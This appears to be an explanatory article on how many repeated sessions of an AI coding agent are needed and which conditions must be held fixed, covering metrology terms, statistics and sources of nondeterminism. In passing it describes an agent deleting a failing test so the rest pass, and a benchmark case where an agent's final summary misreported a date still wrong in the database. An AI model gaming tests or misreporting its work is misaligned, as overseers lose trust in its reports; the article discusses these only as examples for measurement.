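# Repeated sessions of an AI agent: how many are needed and what must be held fixed

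## Sessions, findings and repeatability

An AI agent is a language model together with a program, called the harness, that lets it use tools such as a command line or a web search over many steps. The harness also writes the model's prompts and controls when work continues. Two attempts by the same agent at the same task often take different routes and may end in different results. Anyone who wants to rely on the result of one attempt therefore needs some idea of what other attempts would have produced. This requires repeating the task under fixed conditions, as one would repeat a measurement with a laboratory instrument. Much of the reasoning about how many repetitions are enough and which conditions must stay fixed comes from statistics and from metrology, the science of measurement.

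### One session, step by step

Suppose an engineer maintains the code for a document-sharing website. The code is stored in a repository, a folder of files with a recorded version history. The engineer picks one version and asks a coding agent to review it for bugs.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what happens next in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. The harness first puts a good deal of other text in front of the engineer's request:

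- standing instructions written for the particular model, which ship inside the harness
- definitions of the available tools
- a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission
- any house rules the engineer has saved in configuration files
- a note giving the working directory and the command shell

The harness sends all this to the provider, the service that hosts the model. The provider's server assembles the final prompt from it, and at OpenAI the server also controls the content of the system message. The engineer has written one sentence of a much longer prompt, and parts of the rest can change with a new harness version or a change at the provider.

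The provider then turns the prompt into tokens, which are integers standing for pieces of text, and samples new tokens from the model until it has a reply. If the reply requests a tool call, the harness runs the command on the engineer's machine, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer text back for another reply. In the code review, the first reply might request a list of the files and the second the contents of the file that handles deletions. Bolin notes that a single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The loop stops when a reply contains a message to the user and no tool call. Here the message is a short list of suspected bugs. One is a missing permission check in the function that deletes a document, which checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the document belongs to that visitor.

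Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the record of such an attempt as one long sequence:

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

C₁ is the initial prompt, G_k is the model's reply at step k, R_k is what the tools return, and ⊕ joins the pieces end to end. Everything to the left of a reply in the formula is input to that reply. If one attempt opens the deletion code at step 2 and another opens the login page, the later replies have different inputs in the two attempts. A single differently sampled token can be enough to cause this split. The formula fits harnesses that only append to the history. It does not fit long conversations in Codex, where the harness replaces the history with a shorter list of items after a set number of tokens. Late in a long review, the model may therefore no longer have the full text of a file it read near the start.

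A session is one complete, independent attempt by an agent at a task from a fresh start. A follow-up question in the same conversation does not begin a new session, because the harness includes the earlier messages and tool calls in the new prompt. If an engineer types "are you sure about the permission check?", the model answers with its earlier claim in the prompt. A second attempt in a folder where the first left notes is not independent either. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, repeated one machine-learning task hundreds of times and gave each attempt its own container, an isolated software environment, with nothing carried over from the others. They call each attempt a run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it a trial and its full record a transcript, and other authors write rollout or episode.

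### One finding, three questions

A finding is a distinct thing that the agent reports in a session or that the transcript shows. The missing permission check is a finding the agent reported. If the agent had also deleted a failing test so that the remaining tests passed, that would be a finding too, because the transcript would show it even if the final message didn't mention it. What an agent reports can differ from what happened. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

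Counting findings across sessions also requires a rule for when two descriptions describe the same finding. In this repository, "any user can delete any file" and "the deletion handler lacks an ownership test" refer to one defect. A person or a grading program has to make that judgement the same way for every session, or the count will partly reflect inconsistent judging.

The finding about the permission check raises three separate questions: whether it is true, how often this agent would report it, and whether an agent in another team's setup would report it too.

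An engineer can check whether a finding is true by testing the running software, for example by logging in as one user and trying to delete another user's document. If the attempt fails because a shared layer in a file the agent never opened checks ownership before the deletion function runs, the finding is false. It stays false even if twenty more sessions report it, since all twenty may have skipped the same file. Similarly, a flaw can be real even if only one session in twenty reports it.

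Finding frequency is the share of sessions, under one configuration, in which a given finding appears. If the agent reports the missing check in 6 of 20 sessions, the observed frequency is 0.30. This estimates p, the long-run probability that the agent reports the finding in a session under that configuration. After the engineer's first session, the observed frequency is one out of one, which shows that the agent can report the finding but gives very little information about p.

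A configuration is everything that stays the same across a set of sessions: the task, the model, the harness, the runtime, the provider and the source tree. The runtime is the harness version and the machine it works in, including the container, operating system, tools, memory, processor and time limits. The source tree is the exact set of files the agent receives, at one recorded version. If the engineer runs ten sessions, upgrades the harness and runs ten more, 6 out of 20 is an average over two configurations that may have quite different frequencies.

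Another team might use a different harness, rent the same model from a different provider, or set a shorter time limit. The agent might then report the missing check in fifteen of that team's twenty sessions, or in none. Neither result would contradict the first team's 6 out of 20, because each count applies to a different configuration. Comparing the counts is still useful, particularly if the first team wants to publish its figure for others to use.

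### Repeatability and reproducibility

Metrology has long had separate words for agreement within one setup and agreement across setups. The standard reference, the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012), defines precision as how closely repeated measurements agree under specified conditions. Repeatability is precision when those conditions stay the same, and reproducibility is precision when the location, operators and measuring system differ. Intermediate precision falls between the two. The procedure and location stay the same over an extended period, but other conditions, such as calibrations or operators, may change. ISO 5725-1 (ISO, 2023) describes repeatability and reproducibility as the two extremes of precision, with the least and the most variability in results.

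The VIM's definition of repeatability comes with a list of what has to stay the same. Its authors had measuring instruments in mind, so carrying the list over to an agent takes some interpretation. One reasonable version for the code review is this:

| Condition in the VIM | Counterpart in the code review |
|---|---|
| Same measurement procedure | The same task: identical instruction, and an identical rule for counting findings |
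| Same measuring system | The same model inside the same harness version |
| Same operating conditions | The rest of the runtime: container, operating system, tools, memory, processor, time limits |
| Same location | The same provider, and machines of the same type |
| Same operators | The same rule for anyone who steps in during a session |
| Same or similar objects | The same source tree |
| Short period of time | Sessions hours or a few days apart |

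The row on operators applies to AI agents because many of them pause for a person's approval before running certain commands. *Repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in the reference dictionary of the chemists' union IUPAC, explains that when several operators contribute to one measurement, they should take part in the same way each time. If an engineer approves every command in one session and refuses half of them in the next, the conditions have changed.

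The short period matters more for an agent than the table suggests, because a provider can change what it runs under a model's name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka pinned each agent and model to one identified version or name, which they recorded. They could not pin the build of the model that the hosting service ran, and they did not record it. Although they made 312 of their runs within two days in September 2026, they count any changes at the service during those days as part of the variation they measured. Sessions on a hosted model can approximate repeatability conditions but hardly guarantee them. The same 312 runs spread over six months would have measured something closer to intermediate precision.

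JCGM adds that a condition counts as a repeatability condition only with respect to a specified set of such conditions. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021), which applies the VIM to machine learning, holds that neither repeatability nor reproducibility means anything until the conditions are known and specified. A claim that an agent's findings are repeatable is therefore incomplete until its author lists what stayed the same.

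Neither term describes how close results are to the truth. ISO notes that precision depends only on random error, so precise results can still be far from the true value. For example, a perfectly repeatable agent could report the same false permission bug in every session. ISO uses a separate term, trueness, for how close the long-run average of the results is to the true value.

The formulas are harder to apply to sessions than the terms are. ISO 5725-1 covers only results on a continuous scale, and a session either reports the missing check or does not. The draft fourth edition of ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which was open to a vote from April to July 2026, moves towards covering such cases. It adds a chapter on nominal properties, which have no order or size, and refers to examining them rather than measuring them.

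If each session independently reports a yes-or-no finding, such as a bug, with probability p, two sessions agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.58 at p = 0.3 and 0.82 at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, because sessions that nearly always miss the bug agree with one another as often as sessions that nearly always report it. The rate of agreement is therefore a poor summary unless the frequency of the finding is reported with it.

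Machine-learning authors use these words loosely. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) found a "bewildering range" of terms with conflicting meanings, and recounts how the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, swapped its definitions of reproducibility and replicability. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) surveys definitions, including one from the US National Academies that equates reproducibility with computational reproducibility. That usually involves running the same code on the same data again, which is closer to what the VIM calls repeatability. In work on agents, *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks in business software, calls one model's peak score "not reproducible" based on three attempts under the same conditions, where a metrologist would have said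 "not repeatable". With any paper, it is safest to ignore the word and look for the list of what the researchers held fixed.

### One session and one pass over a benchmark

"Run" is the most confusing of these terms, because authors use it both for a single session and for a full pass through a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a common scoring method. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from software projects, and automated tests decide whether the agent has resolved each one. An agent that attempts every task once therefore completes 500 sessions, which are summarized as a single percentage.

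Bjarnason and colleagues call that whole pass a run, and define its score as the number of tasks solved divided by the number of tasks. Their experiment had 120 such runs, or 60,000 sessions. They also write of "a single run per task", where a run can only mean one session. In *SaaS-Bench* a run is one session. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use the word the same way, and point out that they measure the spread of results on one task rather than a pass rate over many.

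The result of a single session varies much more than the score for a whole pass. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 500 tasks, and a pass consists of one independent session per task. Each session's result is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the score for the whole pass is 0.5/√500, or about 2.2 percentage points, because lucky and unlucky sessions largely cancel.

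Published results show the same contrast. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced an early coding agent of that name, reports six passes over the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The agent solved 52 to 56 tasks per pass (17.33 to 18.67 per cent), but it solved 98 tasks (32.67 per cent) at least once across the six passes, so the set of solved tasks changed while the total stayed nearly constant. In *SaaS-Bench*, one model's score on a single task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 over three sessions, although the researchers reset the software to an identical state before each.

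A benchmark score can therefore stay steady while the findings vary widely. It gives the engineer almost no information about whether the next review of the document-sharing site will mention the permission check. Running many tasks also doesn't count as repetition, because a score can aggregate hundreds of tasks and still be a single run (Jarmak, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*).

When a comparison uses few tasks, one unusual session can account for the whole difference between configurations. Jarmak compared two configurations on a family of five tasks, and one led by 0.054 on average. Its advantage on a single task was 0.300, which contributed 0.060 to the five-task average, more than the entire lead. Jarmak then ran every task three times per configuration. Both configurations scored 0.800 on that task every time, and the overall lead shrank to 0.0035. The original gap had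 come from an unusually low score in one session.

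## What a single session can and cannot show

After the agent reviews the document-sharing site once, the engineer has one report of a missing permission check. If a test on the running software confirms the report, the bug exists, and one session was enough to find it. But one session doesn't show that the agent finds this bug consistently, or even more often than not.

### One result has nothing to agree with

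Repeatability is how closely repeated results agree. It is usually expressed as a standard deviation, variance or similar figure (JCGM, *2.15 measurement precision*). A single session can't measure repeatability because it gives only one value, and at least two are needed.

The formula for the sample variance breaks down at the same point. For results x₁ to xₙ with average x̄, it is

s² = [(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²] / (n − 1)

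The divisor in the sample variance is n − 1 because the n differences from the average always add up to zero, so only n − 1 of them are free to vary. With one session, the average equals the result, so the numerator and divisor are both 0 and the variance is undefined.

Some programs divide by n instead of n − 1, which gives the population standard deviation. With one session, this is always 0, even if the agent's results vary widely between sessions. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents work through ten successive requests on a web application, reports the population figure for models it evaluated three times, which makes it about 18% lower than the n − 1 version. *EvoWeb* calls these estimates coarse. It ran the open-source models only once, so it has no estimate of spread for them, and it warns that score gaps of about 0.01 do not establish a ranking.

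Even a long session gives only one result. The code review may contain hundreds of tool calls, but each one depends on the text before it.

### One out of one, and none out of one

The same argument applies to how often a finding appears. The agent reported the missing check in its only session, an observed frequency of 100%. The question is which values of p, the long-run probability that the agent reports the missing check in a session, could plausibly have produced that result.

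An exact 95% interval excludes a value of p if, at that value, the probability of the observed count or one more extreme in the same direction is below 2.5%. With a single session that reported the bug, the probability of that result is p, so the interval excludes only values below 2.5% and runs from 2.5% to 100%. If the session had not reported the bug, the probability of that result would have been 1 − p, and the interval would run from 0% to 97.5%.

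Both intervals contain everything between 2.5% and 97.5%. Whichever way the session goes, the engineer can rule out only a sliver at one end.

People tend to overlook how little a single session shows when it finds nothing, because a report of no problem looks like good news. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes an audit of ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel, with OpenAI's o3 model. Heelan used plain model calls without tools rather than agent sessions, but the arithmetic is the same. By Heelan's counts, as quoted by providence.root.sx, o3 found a known vulnerability in 8 of 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. At those rates, someone who called each model once would have had an 89% chance of seeing all three miss the bug. With a longer input, o3 found it in only 1 of 100 runs, but in the output of the other runs Heelan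 noticed a report of a similar vulnerability that was new and real.

### What one session does establish

If an agent does something in one session, its probability of doing it under that configuration is above zero. One session in which the agent deletes a failing test therefore refutes the claim that it never deletes tests under that configuration, but a session in which it leaves the tests alone does not establish the claim.

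An independent check of the code can settle whether a reported bug exists, however few sessions report it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe about a thousand sessions on the operating system OpenBSD, at a total cost of under $20,000. One session found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. That session cost less than $50, but the team notes that this price "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could know in advance which session would succeed.

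The team asked each agent to concentrate on a different file, so the sessions were not repeats of one task and do not show a frequency of 1 in 1,000. How often the agent would find the flaw from the same starting point remains unknown. The flaw is still real, and researchers can check for memory errors of this kind with AddressSanitizer, which detects invalid memory access while a program runs. The team had earlier sent Firefox 112 bugs found by another model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 were real.

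An agent's own report is not an independent check of its work. *SaaS-Bench* describes a session in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to process an expense claim across three business applications. At step 124, the agent noticed that it had dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March. It finished at step 210 with a summary that gave the date as 20 March, but the database still had 19 March.

An existence claim can also be true of two models that succeed at very different rates. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox vulnerabilities into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. A single successful session from either model would have shown only that the model can write a working exploit.

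### How far single results move

Three models attempted the expense task three times each. *SaaS-Bench* scores each session by the weighted share of checks that pass:

| Session | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Qwen beats Gemini by 0.70 if only the first session is counted, but loses by 0.60 if only the third is counted. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the task once and scored 0.80, which could come from an agent that scores 0.80 every time or from one whose scores vary between sessions as Qwen's do.

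Doubao scored 0.10 in all three sessions, which the benchmark paper interprets as a sign of a deterministic failure. That may be right, but three sessions are weak evidence. An agent that scored 0.10 in only 70% of its sessions would still get that score three times in a row about a third of the time.

This task was chosen to illustrate variance, so it shows that such swings happen but not how common they are. The paper's overall figures show a smaller effect. Across four models, taking the best of three sessions on each task instead of a single one raised the average score by roughly 8 percentage points.

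Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, gave agents the logs and performance data from 90 web service failures and asked which component had caused each one. With the weaker of two models, GPT-6 Luna, the Codex harness went through all 90 cases three times and ranked the right component first in 62%, 69% and 76% of them. With the stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, no harness's three passes differed by more than 4.5 percentage points. Each agent solved 32–36% of the cases in some passes but not all three with Luna, and 7–8% with Sol.

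The spread on Luna is large enough to reverse a comparison. Bi and colleagues also tested a simpler harness that lets the model query the data in SQL, a database language, and its passes on Luna ranged from 66% to 71%. Averaged over three passes, the two harnesses were almost level, at 68.9% for Codex and 68.5% for the SQL agent. Someone who ran each once could have found Codex about 10 points ahead or about 9 behind.

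One pass on Sol would have come close to the three-pass average. But a reader with only that pass could not have known this, because a single score does not show how much an agent's scores vary between passes.

### One pass over hundreds of tasks

Benchmark authors can reasonably reply that they judge an agent on hundreds of tasks, not one expense claim, so lucky and unlucky sessions cancel out.

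This is largely correct for the overall score. If sessions vary independently, the run-to-run standard deviation of a score p̄ over N tasks is at most √(p̄(1 − p̄)/N), which gives the 2.2 points in the earlier example with 500 tasks. A single pass therefore gives an upper bound on the run-to-run standard deviation, and a difference much larger than that bound is unlikely to be due to chance.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many passes per agent are needed on SWE-bench Verified to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level. One pass each is enough for a 10-point difference, while a 2-point difference takes about nine at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points. They based these calculations on ten runs of every configuration, which gave standard deviations from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Researchers who rely on one pass to detect a moderate difference therefore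 still need earlier repeated runs to estimate the standard deviation.

Those repeats have to come from a similar set-up. Jarmak advises against using a variance estimate from another model or set of tasks. The results for Luna and Sol support this advice, since their spreads differed even though the harness and cases were the same.

The ceiling also assumes that the sessions are independent, which can be tested only by repeating the pass. For a score of 69% on 90 cases, the ceiling is a standard deviation of 4.9 points, but the three Codex passes on Luna have a standard deviation of about 7. With only three passes, the excess could be due to chance. It could also come from something that affected a whole pass at once, such as a change at the provider, and adding more tasks would not average that out.

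A significance test on a single pass from each system does not fix this either. Jarmak recounts a 2018 experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych compared one score from each of two identical systems. Up to 26% of the comparisons were significant, at a threshold meant to allow 5%. The test correctly detected differences between particular runs, but those differences did not reflect a difference between the systems.

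The reply fails entirely for individual tasks and findings. A pass over 500 tasks contains one session per task, so an engineer who wants to know about a particular task has only one success or one failure to go on. Suppose one agent always solves the same 250 tasks and never the others, while a second has an even chance of solving each of the 500. Both average 50%, and a single pass gives no reliable way to tell which agent produced it. Over three passes, the first agent solves 50% of the tasks at least once and the same 50% every time, while the second is expected to solve 87.5% at least once and 12.5% every time.

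Real agents fall in between. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark, ran three trials per task and found that scores dropped two- to threefold when it counted only tasks solved in all three trials instead of tasks solved in at least one.

A smaller experiment shows most clearly that an agent's average score can be steady while its results on individual tasks vary. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran one configuration five times on 32 interactive coding tasks. Its overall quality index averaged 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94, so any single run would have given a decent estimate of the average. But only 15 tasks passed the automatic checks in all five runs, while one failed in all five and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Of the 44 failures across the five runs, 39 were on tasks that the agent passed at least once, so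 a failure in a single run usually did not mean that the agent could not do the task.

Some benchmarks already run each task more than once. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), a paper on comparing coding agents, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five trials per task, and the DeepSWE benchmark uses four.

### Temperature zero and replays

Another way to avoid repeating sessions would be to remove the randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero. The model should then always pick the most probable token. If every session then came out the same, one would be enough.

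In practice, sessions still differ at temperature zero, as the next section explains. Even if they did not, the engineer would need a second session to find out, because one session cannot show that an agent always gives the same answer. Jarmak adds that lowering the temperature changes the distribution under study instead of measuring it more precisely. This is fine if the engineer will also use the agent at temperature zero. Otherwise, the result describes a different configuration from the one the engineer will use.

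Replaying a log can also be mistaken for repeating the session. A replay program starts from the recorded version of the source tree, applies the logged edits, reruns the logged commands and compares the outputs with the originals. A match is evidence that the log is accurate and that the recorded edits produce the final files. A mismatch can reveal a dependence on something unrecorded, such as an installed package or a network response.

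A replay repeats the choices the model made in the first session instead of asking the model to choose again, so a hundred matching replays still contain only one sample of the agent's behaviour. If the agent wrongly reported a missing permission check because it never opened the file where a shared layer checks ownership, the replays won't open that file either.

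## Why identical sessions differ

In a new session the model generates every token again, and the tokens may differ even if the engineer has changed nothing. Some of this variation is deliberate, because providers normally pick tokens at random. The rest comes from rounding on the provider's servers and from tools whose output changes.

### Sampling and temperature

At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The provider's software converts the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

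pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the tokens. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The last column below follows from the paper's figures and shows the chance that two independent sessions pick the same token, p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄².

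| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for details | Deny request | Two sessions agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 76% |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 47% |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 32% |

Most tokens are more predictable than this, for example when the model has already written the first half of a word. But a session contains thousands of tokens. If two sessions had a 99% chance of agreeing at each token, they would have only about a 0.7% chance of still being identical after 500 tokens.

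The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Someone who controls the model, prompt, software and hardware can therefore repeat a sampled reply exactly by reusing the seed. This often fails on ordinary servers because the token probabilities can change between runs even when the draws stay the same. *CoRun* (2026), a paper on serving software, notes that the same prompt can produce different tokens even with a fixed seed and fixed sampling settings.

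### Why temperature zero still varies

The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the software skips the random draw and picks the token with the highest logit. Replies would then be identical if the logits were identical, but the logits depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits but still rounds, so its results can also depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He in September 2025, adds eight numbers that should sum to zero in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results.

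A graphics processor (GPU) that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets the same answer to the last bit, and the calculations a model normally uses to produce a token are repeatable in the same way. Horace He therefore argues against the popular explanation that replies vary mainly because the GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of additions.

The batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, can change between sessions. The low-level GPU programs, called kernels, divide up their additions differently for different batch sizes. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. With a small one, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split a single sum across several cores and then combine the partial totals. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added, so an engineer can send an identical request twice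 and get different logits because other customers were sending more requests the second time.

A tiny rounding difference usually has no visible effect, because the most probable token is far ahead of the rest, but it matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the model assigns a probability of 0.500 to "eggs" and 0.499 to "butter". Rounding can reverse that order, and the model then continues the text from "butter" instead.

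Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these shifts by running the same prompts 50 times alongside different neighbours, on several models and four types of GPU. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely moved, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably. The logits varied by similar amounts throughout, but the same change in logits has less effect on a probability near 0 or 1. With two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their logits changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, so it moves a probability of 0.50 about 25 times as far as one of 0.99. Because the probabilities move, rounding also adds some variation to sessions at ordinary temperatures.

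In his main experiment, Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The final answer can change too. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load on a server changed the answers to 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark. Both experiments compared single replies, whereas an agent may need hundreds of replies to finish one session.

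### What batch-invariant serving fixes and costs

To remove this variation, Horace He uses batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

The deterministic software was also slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after one kernel was improved. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs, have since added deterministic modes. According to *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needs determinism can force its whole batch onto the slower kernels. In its example, a server producing 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests dropped to about 415 when one such request joined them.

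The slowdown from deterministic serving is shrinking. Xin and colleagues found that existing deterministic modes take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as standard serving, while their own method takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Their method keeps many of the fast kernels and fixes the values that the software uses to choose among them. On this evidence, speed is no longer a strong argument against deterministic serving, at least for teams that run their own models. Customers of a hosted model depend on what the provider chooses to run.

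Other things on a server vary besides batch size. The software may process a long prompt in pieces of different sizes, or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. This reuse is especially relevant to agents because each new prompt usually repeats the session so far.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, therefore propose a stricter definition. With the model and deployment fixed, two requests with the same prompt and initial state of the random number generator must produce identical logits and tokens at every position that both reach. They tested four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang. Three passed every comparison on Llama3.1-8B, but none did on Gemma3-4B. With vLLM's two configurations, changing how the server divided Gemma's prompt altered the logits in all 90 comparisons, though this may not have changed every reply, because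 different logits can still produce the same token. A setting labelled "deterministic" therefore needs testing on the model in question. Vosti, the serving program that Qin and colleagues built and formally verified, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than the standard modes.

### Tools, clocks and network replies

A deterministic model will still behave differently if a tool gives it different text. Hydari and Iqbal write the result of an agent's action as O = ℰ(A; E), where A is the action and E is the state of the outside world at that moment. No seed controls E, so two sessions can send the same search query and get different pages because the search index has changed. One session can read a database row before somebody updates it, and the other can read it afterward. A request may also succeed in one session and time out in the other.

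When reviewing the document-sharing site, the agent might run the project's tests. It sees one failing test in the deletion code if the tests finish, but on a busy machine they can hit the time limit first and return only an error message. Memory limits can have a similar effect. Much smaller differences can also matter: many test programs print how long they took, so the output may end in "0.41s" in one session and "0.43s" in the next. These digits are irrelevant to the bug, but they become part of every later prompt and can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

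Researchers can reduce this variation by running the agent on a frozen copy of the environment or by returning recorded tool output. A recording contains replies only to the requests the agent made in the recorded session, so if the agent sends a different query next time, there is nothing to return. A frozen copy of the whole database or website avoids this problem but is harder to build.

A network delay can also change which reply enters the prompt or how many steps the agent completes, if the harness retries slow requests to the provider or times out after a fixed period.

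### How a small difference grows

A one-word difference between two sessions may change a command the agent runs, whereas in a chatbot it may change only the wording of a reply. Once the commands differ, nothing brings the two sessions back onto the same path.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of sessions on the same task token by token to find where they first differed. For the model DeepSWE-preview with a simple harness called nano-agent, the median first difference was at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B with the same harness, it was at token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature zero. Temperature zero delayed the first difference by a few dozen tokens in sessions that were thousands of tokens long.

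In one reported pair of sessions, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Paginator, a class in the web framework Django that divides long lists into pages. Both sessions ran at temperature zero and produced identical text for 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first session then searched a single file, while the second searched the whole directory. The first found the right file but failed the task because it inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax. The second examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

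In the Django case, both sessions used the same search command at the point where they separated, but with different arguments, so comparing tool names alone would have missed the split. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) hypothesizes that agents are much more consistent in the sequence of tools they call than in the arguments they supply.

One pair of sessions is not enough to establish that token 94 decided the outcome. Many later choices also differed, and the session with the broad search might have failed on another attempt. To measure the token's effect, researchers would need to restart the agent many times from each version of it and compare the success rates.

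The benchmark results are firmer evidence that temperature zero does not make an agent's results steadier. Bjarnason and colleagues tested six combinations of model and harness, and in all six the run-to-run standard deviation was at least as large at temperature zero as at the normal setting. For Qwen3-32B with nano-agent, it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. With ten passes per setting, each estimate has an error of about a quarter of its value, so the increases may be due to chance. But if sampling were the only important cause of variation, the standard deviation should have fallen substantially at temperature zero, and there is no sign that it did. Bjarnason and colleagues hosted two of the three models themselves, so the variation is not confined to commercial services shared with other customers.

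Lowering the temperature did change the average for one agent. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at zero, and its results varied no less between runs.

### Variation from the grader

Part of the difference between two scores may come from the grader rather than the agent. A language model that grades the same transcript twice can pass it once and fail it once, for the same reasons that an agent's replies vary.

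Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured variation from grading separately in *MM-ToolSandBox*, a benchmark of 258 scenarios in which an agent works from images and uses simulated phone apps. GPT-5.4 plays the user, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet decides whether the agent succeeded. They ran the whole benchmark three times for each of two agents, with a fresh environment and a fresh simulated user each time. They also had Claude grade one fixed set of transcripts from each agent three times.

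| Model in the agent | Standard deviation, full reruns | Standard deviation, regrading only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 points | 0.95 points |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 points | 0.79 points |

If every full rerun includes one new round of grading, and the grader's variation is independent of the rest, the two variances add. For GPT-5.4, the part that does not come from the grader is √(1.21² − 0.95²), or about 0.75 points, which includes variation in the simulated user. For Kimi, the same subtraction gives an impossible negative variance, so three repeats are evidently too few to separate the two sources precisely. The grader's share is clearly not negligible, though, and a team that reran only the agents would have mistaken it for variation in the agents' behaviour.

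The totals also don't show every changed verdict. One percentage point is a net change of between two and three verdicts out of 258, but more may have flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out. These changes matter when counting a particular finding. If a model decides whether a report mentions the missing permission check, the engineer can save the transcripts and have the model grade each one several times, which usually costs much less than running the agent again.

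Repeated grading does not reveal a grader that is consistently too strict. On 100 transcripts that three experts also judged, Claude passed 34, while the experts' majority vote passed 44. The choice of grader also affected the scores more than repetition did. GPT-5.4's success rate was 41.5% with Claude as the grader and 46.4% with Gemini 3.0 Flash.

### What exact repetition would settle

Pinning the model, harness and source tree removes some causes of variation between sessions, and a team can partly control another, differences between hosts. But sampling, shared servers and live tools still make results vary under a fixed configuration, so the team has to run several sessions to estimate the distribution of results.

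Some engineers, such as He, would object that this accepts too much. He criticizes the attitude that a little more nondeterminism does no harm in a system that is already probabilistic: "We reject this defeatism." The results from Detent and Vosti support He's view that bit-exact inference is achievable. It would be very useful for debugging. If the agent deleted a test in one session, a developer could reproduce the model's replies exactly, given the same tool output, and examine what led to the deletion. An auditor could also rerun a request to check that a provider had used the model it named.

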